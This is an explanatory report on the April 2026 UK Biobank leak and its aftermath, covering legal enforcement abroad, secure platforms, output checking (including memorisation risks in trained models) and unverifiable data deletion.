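Before the incident, UK Biobank often responded to violations with much less than a ban. About 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted their data, despite reminders. The Oversight Committee wants a review of whether to use "more extensive sanctions". UK Biobank plans to monitor researchers more actively and punish violations more firmly when it reopens, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from November.

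On 29 April 2026, the criminal investigations section of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asked UK Biobank for information to determine whether a third party had committed an offence under section 170. The ICO was not investigating UK Biobank itself in that enquiry.

A prosecutor would have to show that the records were personal data. UK Biobank's agreement could complicate this. It requires researchers to treat the data "as if" they were personal, but adds that a researcher should not be able to re-identify anyone from them. A defence lawyer could cite that statement, which is meant to reassure participants, to argue that the data were not personal. The argument might fail, since UK Biobank holds the key that links the codes to people, and data that can be linked this way usually count as personal.

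In 2018, in another case involving borrowed logins, a court sentenced a man to six months in prison for using his colleagues' credentials at a car repair firm to reach thousands of customers' records. The ICO prosecuted him under the Computer Misuse Act, which allows prison sentences, rather than under data protection law. The same charge might apply to someone who gets into a research platform through a colleague's account, if British investigators could bring that person to court.

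The number of prosecutions is a poor guide to whether the threat of prison works. A low number could mean that the threat deters people or that investigators miss most offences. In a Research Data Center, the terminals also give researchers little opportunity to take records, so even if no one there ever broke the rules, that would not show how much the oath contributes.

### Enforcing a contract abroad

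Disputes under UK Biobank's agreement go to the English courts under English law. Before suing, the parties' representatives have ten business days to settle the matter, and senior staff then have another thirty. If mediation doesn't resolve it within ten more, either side may sue. An ordinary claim takes at least ten weeks to reach a court, though UK Biobank can ask for an urgent order at any time.

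An English court order has no direct force over a hospital in China. UK Biobank would have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce it, unless the hospital had assets in Britain or chose to obey. It would also need to prove what happened, with all the witnesses and computers in China. A complete victory would bring money, but in April 2026 UK Biobank first needed to get the listings taken down before anyone bought the data.

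UK Biobank therefore worked mostly outside the contract. It wrote to the hospitals, hired a Chinese law firm to send take-down notices and asked the British government to approach Alibaba, which owns the website. Alibaba removed the listings with help from the Chinese government, although neither had any obligation to UK Biobank under the agreement. The Oversight Committee's account of who exported the data relies heavily on what the institutions told UK Biobank, which had little opportunity to check it.

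Criminal law has a similar limit, because British police cannot arrest a suspect in China. The Census Bureau avoids most of this problem by having researchers work inside the United States, where it controls the computers and the courts can try offenders.

### Penalties from employers and publishers

A penalty that affects a researcher's career can work across borders without a court. UK Biobank reserves the right to tell an offender's institution, funders and regulators about a serious breach. The institution can dismiss a researcher or expel a student, and it can gather evidence that the data holder cannot. After the April 2026 incident, the principal investigator at Tongji Hospital reported that the hospital had inspected every storage device used by the temporary employee involved.

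Publishers can enforce data terms by refusing or retracting papers. UK Biobank requires authors to put its name in the title or abstract and to give their application number, so an editor could ask for the number and check that the project covers the work. In 2009 *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the retraction of a paper on the genetics of substance dependence because it had appeared before the embargo on its NIH data ended.

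Losing access can itself disrupt research. When UK Biobank closed its platform in April 2026, users wrote that the closure threatened thesis deadlines, conference submissions and milestones on funded projects. An indefinite ban would do more damage than this closure, which affected users who had done nothing wrong and expected to regain access.

These sanctions do little to deter someone who doesn't plan to stay in research, such as a temporary employee who wants to sell a file. They also depend on employers investigating honestly. UK Biobank can ban every researcher at an institution for one person's breach, which gives colleagues a strong reason to guard their passwords. But it also gives the institution a reason to blame a single junior employee, or to keep quiet about a leak that nobody outside has noticed.

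## Choosing where the work happens: downloads or secure platforms

A contract can forbid a researcher to share records, but how easily she could share them anyway depends on where she works with them. The data holder can send her a copy, let her log in to a secure platform from her own desk, or require her to work in a supervised room. It can also run her code for her without giving her access to the records, as Census Bureau staff did for users of the bureau's synthetic files.

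| Setting | Where the records are | What a dishonest user would have to do | What an honest user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | On computers at every recipient institution | Copy a file | Very little |
| Remote secure platform | On the holder's servers, or a supplier's | Get a file past the export controls, or photograph the screen | Some software, and the freedom to take files away |
| Supervised room | On the holder's servers | The same, with staff nearby | Travelling time, and the internet while working |
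| Code sent to the data | On the holder's servers | Hide records in the results | Any sight of the records |

Borrowing an approved researcher's account is harder in a supervised room, where staff know who should be at each terminal. Outsiders used borrowed accounts in two of the three UK Biobank exports of April 2026, and staff in such a room would probably have noticed them. But UK Biobank's users work in more than 60 countries, and few could travel to a room in Britain.

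Having staff run a researcher's code for her suits planned analyses, but she can't open the underlying rows to find out why a result looks odd. A team training software to find tumours in scans could hardly work this way, because it has to look at the scans. Staff still have to read the results before sending them back, since a program can print the records it was meant to summarise.

Moving from downloads to a platform changes which leaks are likely. If 1,500 institutions each have a 1% chance of losing their copy in a year, the holder should expect about 15 leaks a year. A platform has two other weak points. Someone may break into the platform itself, with chance *q*, or someone at one of the *n* approved institutions may get records past its controls, with chance *r* for each institution. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then

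1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)^*n*.

Suppose *q* is 1%. If *r* is one in a thousand, the expected number of leaks falls to about 1.5 a year, but the chance of at least one is still 78%. That chance falls to 2.5% only if *r* is one in 100,000. A break-in then accounts for about two fifths of the risk, and it could expose everything on the platform at once.

### Security standards for people who download

dbGaP still sends out copies, so NIH has tried to make the recipients' computers safer. Since January 2025 it has required institutions that receive controlled genomic data to protect them to a standard called NIST SP 800-171. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, wrote it for sensitive but unclassified government information on computers outside government. Its second revision lists 110 requirements. An organisation must, for example, limit who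 can log in, keep records of what users do, encrypt sensitive files on portable devices and train its staff. If a university keeps the data with a commercial cloud company, that company's systems have to meet the standard too. Because dbGaP approvals last one year, every continuing project had to accept the new terms by about January 2026.

NIH relies on self-attestation and doesn't inspect the computers before it releases the data, whereas the Census Bureau inspects researchers' home workspaces by video. A university can also attest before it meets every requirement, though the standard requires it to write a plan saying how and by when it will correct any shortfall. This is sensible, because a rule that allowed no gaps would tempt universities to hide them. But the signed statement doesn't show whether a university has gaps or how many, so a data access committee can't use it to tell a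 well-protected laboratory from one that has only promised to improve.

As a federal agency, NIH must secure dbGaP's computers under SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that NIST condensed into a shorter list for outside organisations. Once a university downloads a file, though, only the university's own security protects that copy.

These standards mainly help against hackers and badly configured computers. They do little to stop an approved user from giving the file to a friend, because the user is allowed to have it. They also favour universities that already do government work and have paid for the necessary systems, a complaint Lucina Uddin made on behalf of poorer institutions.

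### How UK Biobank moved to a platform

When UK Biobank opened in 2012, it supplied data by download, which was then the usual method for research data. Over the next twelve years it sent de-identified files to tens of thousands of researchers, according to the UK Biobank report on the April 2026 incident.

UK Biobank first built a platform because its files would be too large for most universities to download and store. In 2019 the Wellcome Trust, the government's research funding agency and four companies paid to sequence the whole genomes of all 500,000 participants, which would produce petabytes of data. Wellcome gave UK Biobank £20 million for a platform to analyse the data, and development began in 2020. DNAnexus, an American company, supplied the software, and the data was stored on cloud servers in Britain. The four companies got access in late 2020, and all approved researchers got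 it in September 2021.

Researchers have never been able to download UK Biobank's whole genome sequences. But until 2024 they could download most of the other data, including health records and questionnaire answers, from its older system or from the platform itself. The tightest control therefore covered the genomes, which UK Biobank thinks pose little practical risk, while researchers could download hospital diagnoses as ordinary files. *The Guardian* later found a volunteer's diagnoses among them.

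In May 2024 UK Biobank decided that new projects would use only the platform, and it told researchers on 5 July. Every file it supplied to a new project workspace was now marked as non-downloadable. DNAnexus then did the same for the files in thousands of existing workspaces, finishing in August. UK Biobank also required everyone to take a training course before using the platform, and in the second half of the year it trained tens of thousands of people on existing projects.

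Two groups kept copies of the data. About 3,000 projects that had already downloaded it could keep it until their three-year contracts ended, the last of them in April 2027. The second group was institutions with exemptions, which UK Biobank introduced after researchers abroad who worked on medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. In June 2026 about 200 institutions had exemptions, usually valid until the end of the year.

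### The files researchers made themselves

The platform blocked downloads of the files that UK Biobank supplied, but not of new files containing the same information. For example, a researcher could not download a supplied table with one row per participant and a column for each diagnosis. But if she opened it in a statistics program, deleted a column and saved the rest under a new name, the platform treated the new file as her own work and let her download it, just as it would a table of averages.

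UK Biobank couldn't just block these files as well, because researchers have to take results away to publish them, and scientific journals require summary statistics. A results file and a disguised copy of the records can have the same format, so someone has to check the contents to tell them apart, and UK Biobank had no system for doing that. Its rules forbade researchers to pass off participants' records as results, and it taught them this in training. According to UK Biobank, the people behind all three sale listings are thought to have modified the records before exporting them.

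The same weakness presumably extended to genetic data. The platform kept the raw sequences inside it, but a researcher could have made a much smaller table of each participant's variants, the part of a genome that most studies use.

Even with this gap, the platform was better than downloads at preventing accidents. Researchers often have to publish their analysis code, and some had uploaded participants' files along with it because they kept code and data together on their own computers. If the data never leave the platform, a researcher who accidentally publishes everything stored with the code exposes no records. The Oversight Committee expects this kind of leak to stop once researchers no longer hold copies. But a user who intended to take records from the platform in 2024 could do so with only a little extra work.

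### Closing the platform

UK Biobank suspended the platform for everyone on 23 April 2026 at the British government's request. Staff began at 10:45 so that they would finish before a minister told Parliament about the incident, and they cut off analyses that were still running. At 12:15 UK Biobank e-mailed 28,582 researchers and told them to expect the platform back in early May.

The speed of the suspension shows one advantage of a platform. UK Biobank could stop every platform user at once with a decision and a few hours' work, but it could only write to institutions with downloaded copies and ask them to stop. About 1,200 projects still held such copies in April, and closing the platform did not affect those files. The suspension therefore fell hardest on researchers who had moved to the platform, as UK Biobank had wanted them to.

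UK Biobank waived the charges for data storage during the closure and for the analyses the closure had interrupted. It also extended every project, and every researcher's computing credits, by six months, according to its *Re-opening the UKB-RAP* (UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform). New data releases stopped too, and UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the likely date of the next one.

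### The government's July guidance

On 2 July, while the platform was closed, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets out its expectations for government-funded holders of human genomic data. UK Biobank should be among them, since the Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health and Care Research are two of its main funders. The guidance covers how holders should decide on applications, which existing cyber and personnel security requirements apply, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad.

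The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) lists secure platforms, controls on international access, and protective measures based on the Five Safes among the guidance's main safeguards. Jonathan Fennelly-Barnwell, the authority's interim director of approvals, adds that these technical safeguards are one part of research governance, and that the organisation responsible for a study should keep oversight of how its researchers use data.

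Britain and the United States have responded differently to the same worry. The British guidance favours keeping genomic data on a platform and asks data holders to weigh foreign applications. NIH still lets researchers download the data, but it sets stricter requirements for recipients' computers and excludes institutions in six countries outright.

### Reopening in stages

UK Biobank planned to readmit researchers from September 2026. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* makes the date depend on three things:

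- Outside experts have to give assurance that the platform is secure. New controls are to stop any data from being downloaded without a check, and similar ones are to block uploads from untrusted sources.
- The government departments and public bodies that supply health records have to be satisfied with the platform's security.
- The researcher's project and institution have to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of data from finished projects.

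The last condition gives UK Biobank more leverage over institutions than its reminder letters did. If a university has ignored requests to confirm deletion, its researchers on other projects now cannot work until it responds.

*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) set out a staged plan in which researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download any results. Later in the year staff would start checking a limited number of files by hand. By early 2027 UK Biobank aimed to have an automated system that would let researchers take out all their results. The Oversight Committee's more detailed timetable had the part of that system that judges each file finished between April and June 2027, so early 2027 may be optimistic.

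The platform did not reopen in September. Researchers commented under Collins's announcement on 7, 10 and 14 September to ask for news, and one asked whether people could at least continue their analyses without downloading anything. According to Caixin, Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent cybersecurity firm had confirmed that the platform met security requirements. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data, and it promised to contact project leaders as soon as approval came. Approval was still pending on 13 November, according to Caixin. By then the closure had lasted nearly seven months, longer than the six-month extension meant to make up for it.

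The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a later notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, describes the dataset as "reopening". A UK Biobank training officer is due to speak there about the staged return and what researchers may take off the platform. This suggests that approval has come or is close, but the notice gives no approval date and doesn't say whether anyone has logged in yet.

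### Gains and costs

UK Biobank's platform could give researchers better data as well as keep it safer. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed that UK Biobank would not offer family doctors' records on the platform until it could check exports. Stricter controls can therefore let researchers use data that a holder would never have sent out as a file. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *TRE Green Paper* argues that platforms would also address public concerns about the "release" of extracts from people's records. The alliance noted that this need not change access to existing research cohorts, of which UK Biobank is one.

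Some data holders have made their most sensitive material available only on secure platforms. Genomics England, the government-owned company that sequences NHS patients' genomes, describes its platform in its *Privacy notice* as "a reading library not a lending library". Approved researchers work on restricted, de-identified datasets inside the platform, and the company admits users from abroad only if their countries meet its conditions.

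Researchers lose tools in exchange. They can install any program on their own computers, but a platform limits them to what the supplier supports. Imaging researchers had reason to object, since in mid-2024 UK Biobank itself thought the platform could not yet handle some kinds of image analysis or other very large computations. The new controls on uploads may restrict researchers further, because they often bring in their own code and reference files. They also pay for computing on the platform, so a university that already owns suitable machines may pay twice. Wellcome has covered part of the cost with computing credits.

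Dependence on one supplier is harder to fix. DNAnexus had to change the download settings on old workspaces before UK Biobank's 2024 policy could take full effect. After the incident, UK Biobank had to ask DNAnexus for archived logs going back to mid-2024 to find out what had happened on its own platform, and it has warned that these logs may be incomplete. A supplier fault or dispute could stop every project at once, as the closure did.

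UK Biobank has extended the original six-year contract by up to two years. It expects a new platform to start in 2028, with DNAnexus and Amazon Web Services continuing to run and host the present one until then. Under the tender notice, the new platform is bought separately from cloud hosting and the system for checking exports, so UK Biobank could replace one supplier without replacing the others. The change will still be awkward because UK Biobank hopes the present platform will be ready for assessment as an NHS secure data environment by the end of 2027, and the new one may have to go through the same assessment soon afterwards.

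If UK Biobank's test of outside hosting succeeds, a failure at one supplier would interrupt fewer researchers' work. But UK Biobank would also have to judge the security of computers it doesn't run, and it would learn no more from a signed assurance than NIH does.

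## Checking what leaves a secure platform, including trained models

A file of results can also contain records, so many secure platforms use output checking, which means inspecting files before they leave. They often call the checkpoint an airlock because a file waits there, out of the researcher's control, until a reviewer releases it or sends it back. medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described UK Biobank's platform as running "seemingly without output checking" a month before the charity found its data on sale.

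### From request to release

*OpenSAFELY Airlock*, by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, describes how researchers request the release of files from OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' records. A researcher looks through the output files in her workspace, chooses the ones she needs and submits a release request. An output checker reviews the request and releases the files, rejects the request or returns it with questions. If the request is returned, the researcher can answer the questions, replace a file with a corrected version, or withdraw a file or the whole request.

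Genomics England's checkers ask whether a file fits the registered project's goals, whether releasing it would weaken the security of the dataset, and whether anyone could identify a participant from it. Genomics England's *Understanding Airlock rules for data export* lists statistical tables, summary graphs and analysis scripts among the files that may leave. Participants' ID numbers and raw data may not, and records of individuals may leave only in rare cases. Checking files against the project's goals lets the company compare what a researcher did with what she told the data access committee she planned to do.

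Genomics England's *Airlock enabling ethical and secure data access in clinical genomics research* reports that when the team refuses a file, it tells the researcher how to rework it. More than 400 peer-reviewed papers have come out of the platform under this process. Checking evidently doesn't have to stop research, though the number of papers doesn't show how long researchers waited or which results they gave up on.

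### The common rules

A minimum cell count rule bars the release of any figure that describes fewer than a set number of people. Genomics England masks counts of patients below five, because if a table showed three people in one village with a rare disease, their neighbours could guess who they were.

Readers can work out a hidden count if the table still shows the total and the other counts. For example, if a table lists 12 men, a masked number of women and a total of 15, there were three women. UK Biobank advises researchers to leave hidden counts out of totals or, if they round counts instead, to use multiples of at least five and add up the rounded figures. It also advises that websites where visitors can look up summary statistics have at least 100 participants in each cell. This guidance is for publishing, so it did not control what left the platform.

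Totals of money need a different rule, called a dominance rule. Suppose ten steel firms in a county sold £100 million of steel between them, of which the largest sold £85 million and the second largest £10 million. Ten firms would pass a minimum count of five. But the second firm can subtract its own sales from the total and learn that its rival sold at most £90 million, which is within 6% of the truth. One common version of the rule blocks a total *T* if

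*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions and *p* is the margin that the agency wants to protect. With *p* set at 10, the left side is £5 million and the right side £8.5 million, so the total can't leave.

Subtraction across two files is harder to catch. Suppose one researcher counts the participants from a small town who have had treatment for depression, and another researcher, on a different project, counts only those in the same group who are under 80. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number aged 80 or over.

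| Table | Participants | Treated for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone from the town | 412 | 37 |
| Those under 80 | 411 | 36 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Each table is harmless alone, and every published count is far above five. Together, the tables show that exactly one participant is 80 or over and that this person has been treated for depression. A neighbour who knows that an 85-year-old man in the town took part can therefore learn of his treatment.

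Rounding to the nearest five would hide him, because both tables would then show 410 participants and 35 treated. But rounding fails for one in five pairs of consecutive numbers, because they round to different multiples of five. If the true numbers treated had been 38 and 37, for example, they would have rounded to 40 and 35, and a neighbour who knew that he was the only participant over 80 could have drawn the same conclusion.

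A checker who sees one request at a time cannot prevent this, because that requires comparing each new table with all the earlier ones. UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), a notice inviting bids for an automated checker, reports 5,000 publications in the previous year. Even if each contained only one table, there would be about 12.5 million pairs to compare.

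### Fixed rules or judgement

Platforms can apply these rules mechanically or treat them as a starting point. Mechanical rules are quick, consistent and easy to automate, but they can block safe results and let through revealing ones. A count of three may be harmless if it is the number of participants with a missing blood pressure reading. A table with no small numbers can still expose everyone in it. If a study reports that all 60 workers tested at a named factory had used an illegal drug, the figure passes any ordinary minimum count, but anyone who knows that a particular worker was tested learns that the worker had used the drug.

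Genomics England calls its approach principles-based, meaning that its checkers assess each case individually. It keeps the threshold of five for patient counts but sets some kinds of request aside for discussion. This handles both awkward cases above if the checker understands the research well enough to notice them. But it takes more staff time, and two checkers may reach different decisions about the same file.

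UK Biobank's notice describes manual checking as costly and not failsafe, but gives no error rate. The rate is hard to measure, since a checker who wrongly releases a file may never learn of the mistake. A platform could test its checkers with planted cases, as with access committees. It would also need to count the safe files they refuse, because those errors hinder researchers.

### UK Biobank's automated checker

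UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported that checking by hand at the charity's scale would need more than 80 full-time staff. If each works about 1,500 hours a year, that is 120,000 hours, or 24 hours for each of the 5,000 publications. Checking the tables in one paper takes far less time than that, so much of the work presumably comes from intermediate results and unpublished files. The limited manual service planned for the first months after reopening will therefore probably have to ration what researchers can take out.

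The automated system has two parts: an interface that receives files and moves them through the process, and what UK Biobank calls the decision engine, which scores each file. The engine applies written rules with adjustable thresholds to estimate how much the file discloses about participants. A separate component scores the researcher's credibility from their record on UK Biobank's systems. The system then rates each file green (pass), red (fail) or amber (unclear). A person should review amber files, and the researcher's score affects how that review is done.

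The researcher's score could save staff time, because a team with years of clean exports is less likely to need close attention. But the outsiders in April 2026 used borrowed accounts, and a good score on those accounts would have helped them unless the system also detected that the request was unusual.

A dishonest user could also hide records inside a genuine result. A study that searches the whole genome may test ten million variants and report an effect for each. Statistical software typically stores numbers to about 15 significant digits, but readers rarely need more than five. The ten spare digits in each row would have room for more than 600 yes-or-no facts about every one of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants. The file would look normal, and its leading digits would be correct. Rounding every number before release would destroy the hidden records and barely affect honest researchers,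 so it makes sense to round all files, not only suspicious ones.

In April 2026 Collins expected the automated system to be finished around the end of the year, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. Collins later aimed for early 2027, but the Oversight Committee's second-quarter date for the decision engine is safer to plan around. The interface was due first, in October or November 2026. UK Biobank chose a supplier for the engine on 22 May, for a contract not due to start until the end of July, and published the details on 28 August.

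That date affects access to new data as well as exports, because UK Biobank is now withholding all newly linked health records, not just those from family doctors, until its new security measures are in place.

### Trained models as outputs

A checker can find out what each number in a table means, but a trained model may contain millions or billions of numbers, almost none with a meaning to look up. Researchers still have good reasons to want to export these models. For example, a model that finds tumours in scans helps patients only if hospitals can run it.

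Some models contain records by design. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a new patient's outcome by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so the model file includes those patients' rows. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and if only one patient reaches the end of a branch, the tree reveals that patient's outcome. A checker can extend the ordinary rules to cover both, refusing nearest-neighbour models outright and requiring at least five or ten patients at the end of every branch of a decision tree.

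Neural networks, which underlie most current AI, can memorise rows of their training data, though they do not store them in a readable form. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on the training examples. A general pattern does this well for typical patients, but if a patient's combination of illnesses fits no pattern, the network can reduce its error only by learning that patient's details. People with the most unusual records are therefore the most exposed, and they are also the easiest to recognise.

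UK Biobank's Oversight Committee thinks there is a "reasonable prospect" that someone holding a model trained on participants' records could prompt it to reproduce them, and wants a faster review. The planned decision engine may not solve the problem, since UK Biobank's notices describe rules for detecting sensitive information in files but no test for trained models. Searching a model's weights for participants' codes or rows of diagnoses would find nothing, even if the right prompt could make the model output the diagnoses.

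### How attacks test for memorised records

The usual way to find out whether a model has memorised its data is to attack it. In a membership attack, the tester tries to tell whether a known person's record was in the training data, which is the question Homer and colleagues asked about DNA in a mixture. A model tends to be more confident about records it has trained on. The tester therefore sets a confidence threshold, guesses that every record above it was in the training data, and checks the guesses against the truth. The attacker's advantage is

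(share of training records flagged) − (share of other records flagged).

An advantage of zero means the attack is no better than guessing, but a low average can hide serious exposure. Suppose a tester runs the attack on 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, and it flags 20 of the first group and one of the second. The advantage is only 0.019, yet 20 of the 21 people flagged were in the training data. A checker should therefore look at the most exposed patients as well as the average.

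In an attribute attack, the tester knows most of a person's record and tries to infer the rest. She tests each possible value for the missing field, such as "diabetic" and "not diabetic", and sees which makes the model most confident. A correct guess can be misleading, because a model may predict diabetes from age and weight even for someone who wasn't in its training data. The attack shows memorisation only if it works better on people in the training data than on similar people outside it.

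For models that generate text, a holder can plant an invented record before training, such as a fictional patient with a random six-digit code. After training, the tester asks the model to rank all the possible codes by likelihood. If there are *N* possible codes and the planted one comes in at rank *r*, a standard measure of memorisation is

log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*.

With a million possible codes, a planted code scores about 20 if it ranks first and about 1 if it ranks in the middle. A high score is strong evidence of memorization, because the model could not have learned a random code from a general pattern. The record must be planted before training, so the holder must know about the project early.

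### What platforms allow

Genomics England does not let researchers take trained models out of its secure platform. Its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows them to bring a model in after a review, train it on one group of participants and apply it to another. They may then take out test statistics and other results that meet the ordinary rules. Anyone can enforce the export ban without understanding the model, but it also blocks models that have memorised no participant data.

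HIC, the University of Dundee's health data platform, decides case by case whether a trained model can be released. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, a risk assessment checks whether the researchers understand the dangers and have documented the work, and a separate technical review examines the model. HIC reserves the right to refuse release. If researchers change their plans midway, HIC may have to reassess the project, which can add costs. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* asks researchers to discuss their plans at the start.

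DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), a green paper from the British project GRAIMATTER, also emphasizes timing. Its recommendations cover the period before a project starts, the work on the platform and the release of the model. Once a researcher asks to export a finished model, planting a test record or choosing a safer method would require training it again.

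medConfidential would keep large models inside permanently. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group argues that researchers can do all the testing on the platform and publish what they learn. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which found that the drug dexamethasone improved outcomes for certain patients. Doctors can read such a finding, compare it with others and challenge it. They can't do that with a file of many gigabytes that may contain patient data.

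The group medConfidential also criticises a model trained on patient records in NHS England's secure environment. It says the team publicly claimed success although the team had not asked for any outputs to be checked before the project was paused, and it asks what the claims were based on. Whatever the answer, a statement that a model predicts heart attacks accurately is itself a result from protected data, so it should go through the same check as a table.

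The argument for exporting only findings is strong where a finding can replace the model. It's weaker for the tumour detector, because no one can write down what it has learned as a finding. One compromise would be to keep that model on the platform and let hospitals send scans to it. Membership attacks can also work through such queries if the replies show how confident the model is, but the holder could limit the number of queries, hide the confidence scores and withdraw the model if an attack succeeded.

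### What a checker can and cannot decide

A checker can learn a lot about a model without reading its weights. Because it was trained on the platform, she can inspect the training code, confirm which records it used and count the weights. She can also run the attacks. A successful attack is a clear reason to refuse release, but even if they all fail, someone may later try a better one on a released copy, which no one can recall.

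She cannot rule out that the researcher has deliberately hidden data in the model. In a model with 100 million weights of 32 bits each, the less significant halves of the weights could together hold 3,200 bits about every UK Biobank participant, and changing those bits would barely affect the model's predictions. Rounding the weights would erase this hidden data, just as it erases spare digits in a table. It would not remove records that the researcher had trained the model to memorise, because those are spread through the digits the model needs.

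The best assurance comes from the training method. Differential privacy also works for training, where the added noise limits how far any one person's record can change the weights. The limit is a number, ε, and smaller values protect better. In the strictest form of the method, no membership attack, including one that nobody has invented yet, can have an advantage greater than

(*e*^ε − 1)/(*e*^ε + 1).

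This is 5% when ε is 0.1, 46% when ε is 1, and above 99.9% when ε is 8, so a researcher could truthfully say that she used differential privacy while guaranteeing almost nothing. Small values of ε make models less accurate, especially for patients with rare conditions, because the noise obscures their records. With differential privacy, the checker has to verify the training code and the value of ε, which a trained person can do, and no longer has to judge the finished weights. For valuable models, staff could rerun the approved code and release their own copy, so that the researcher never handles the file that leaves.

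## Ending access: deletion that cannot be verified

Output checking does not cover copies that researchers downloaded before it was introduced. The data holder relies on each recipient to delete all of these copies when the project ends and to report truthfully that it has done so.

### What closing a project involves

NIH requires a dbGaP investigator to destroy the data when she closes her project, except for data that her institution must keep under the law, its own record-keeping policy or a journal's rules. The institution stays responsible for whatever it keeps. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* reports that one user who moved to another institution and downloaded data there without a new request had to destroy the files.

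According to its *Project Management FAQs*, UK Biobank expects the principal investigator and the lead collaborators at other institutions to write a final report, return their results, upload their publications, delete all participant data, and confirm the deletion on a form. They can keep their findings.

According to UK Biobank's *Closing your project*, the form lists places where the data might have been, such as servers, devices and cloud storage. For each place the researcher selects yes or no, and after a yes chooses a deletion method from a menu. One method for Windows servers uses a program that overwrites the empty space on the disk. Ordinary deletion often removes only the computer's record of where a file is, and someone with the right software can recover the contents until new data replaces them.

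### Why a certificate proves little

The form records what the investigator knows and remembers. Suppose her group downloaded a table of diagnoses, and the university's servers copied it to a backup every night. A doctoral student put part of it on his own laptop and later took a job abroad. A colleague saved a reworked version, still with one row per participant, under a file name only that colleague would recognise. When the project ends, the investigator deletes the shared folder and in good faith answers "no" to the question about personal devices. UK Biobank receives the same form it would get from a group with no copies left.

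Copying a file does not change the original, so the data holder cannot tell how many copies exist. The recipient's computers may have logs that would help, but the holder cannot read them.

University procedures verify the deletion of some copies better than others. At the University of Sheffield, the IT staff who delete a project's folder send the request back if they still find files in it, and their job ticket is evidence that the folder has gone. For any other copies, including altered ones, a manager asks the project team and then signs the certificate. ELIXIR Luxembourg (2025), which hosts controlled-access data, has a more demanding form. The investigator signs once to confirm having thoroughly reviewed every laboratory computer and the personal devices that staff and students use, and having deleted copies on servers, backups and cloud storage. But few investigators could search a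 former student's laptop.

### What UK Biobank reported

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported some of its June 2026 figures by institution and others by project. The two counts are hard to convert because an institution can have many projects and a project can involve several institutions, each with its own agreement.

| Unit | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | About 1,500 | Those that UK Biobank allowed to download data before its 2024 change of policy |
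| Institutions | About 700 | Those whose agreements had expired and that had not confirmed deletion |
| Institutions | About 200 | Those with an exemption that let them keep downloading after the change |
| Projects | More than 4,000 | Those that received downloads between 2012 and mid-2024 |
| Projects | About 1,200 | Those still running with downloaded data in April 2026 |

More than 2,800 projects with downloads had therefore ended by April 2026, and all of them should have deleted their data. The Committee did not say how many had confirmed the deletion.

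medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* concludes from these figures that about half of the institutions never confirm deletion. Dividing 700 by 1,500 does give 47%. But some of the 1,500 had only projects that were still running, so they had nothing to confirm yet, and the failure rate among institutions that owed a confirmation was probably higher. On the other hand, an institution that hasn't confirmed may still have deleted everything. The figure of 700 measures missing paperwork, and nobody knows how many copies lie behind it. medConfidential also objects that UK Biobank has not named the exempted institutions or said what data they received.

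So many groups may have failed to reply mainly because deletion falls due just when they stop needing anything from UK Biobank. The paper is out, the contract has expired and the postdoctoral researcher who managed the files has left. Responding to a reminder from UK Biobank then means doing work that brings the group no benefit.

The running projects may also take longer to finish than the Committee expected. If UK Biobank's six-month extension covers projects working on downloads, researchers could legitimately keep some copies until October 2027 instead of April. UK Biobank's guidance on managing projects also lets researchers request 12 more months to finish work on data held on their own computers.

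### The institution-wide lock-out

UK Biobank's *What must I have done before I can access the UKB-RAP?* says that none of an institution's researchers can now use the platform until the institution has confirmed deletion for all its completed projects. Until then, UK Biobank will not consider the institution's new applications or requests for extensions either. If a project's leader has not replied, UK Biobank turns to a senior contact at the institution. The science minister, Lord Vallance, pointed out that UK Biobank's agreement is with the institution, in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026).

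The rule gives a university's current users a strong reason to chase colleagues whose projects ended years ago. A geneticist who has followed every rule could lose months of work because a retired professor does not answer e-mails. The rule is also hardest on the universities that have used UK Biobank most. If each completed project has a 90% chance of being in order, a university with five such projects has a 59% chance that all of them are (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and a university with twenty has a 12% chance.

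The pressure produces confirmations of deletion that may be inaccurate. If a dean's signature would put 200 researchers back to work, she has a strong incentive to sign after a brief search, and UK Biobank can't tell a brief search from a thorough one. The rule also puts no pressure on institutions that no longer use UK Biobank, and these may well be the ones that ignored the reminders. It covers only completed projects and does not affect the copies that running projects and exempted institutions still hold.

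UK Biobank does not appear to have published a newer count of missing confirmations. The lock-out could not have any added effect on an individual institution while the platform was closed to everyone.

### Outside inspectors

The Oversight Committee wanted audits as well as confirmations. In August UK Biobank chose two firms, the accountants KPMG and the standards body BSI, to contact about 1,000 institutions, collect evidence of deletion and report on it. It skipped a competitive tender, citing "extreme and unavoidable urgency", according to UK Biobank's *Data deletion Inspections* (2026). Only about 700 institutions had failed to confirm deletion, so the inspectors must also be contacting others, perhaps including some that had already filled in the form.

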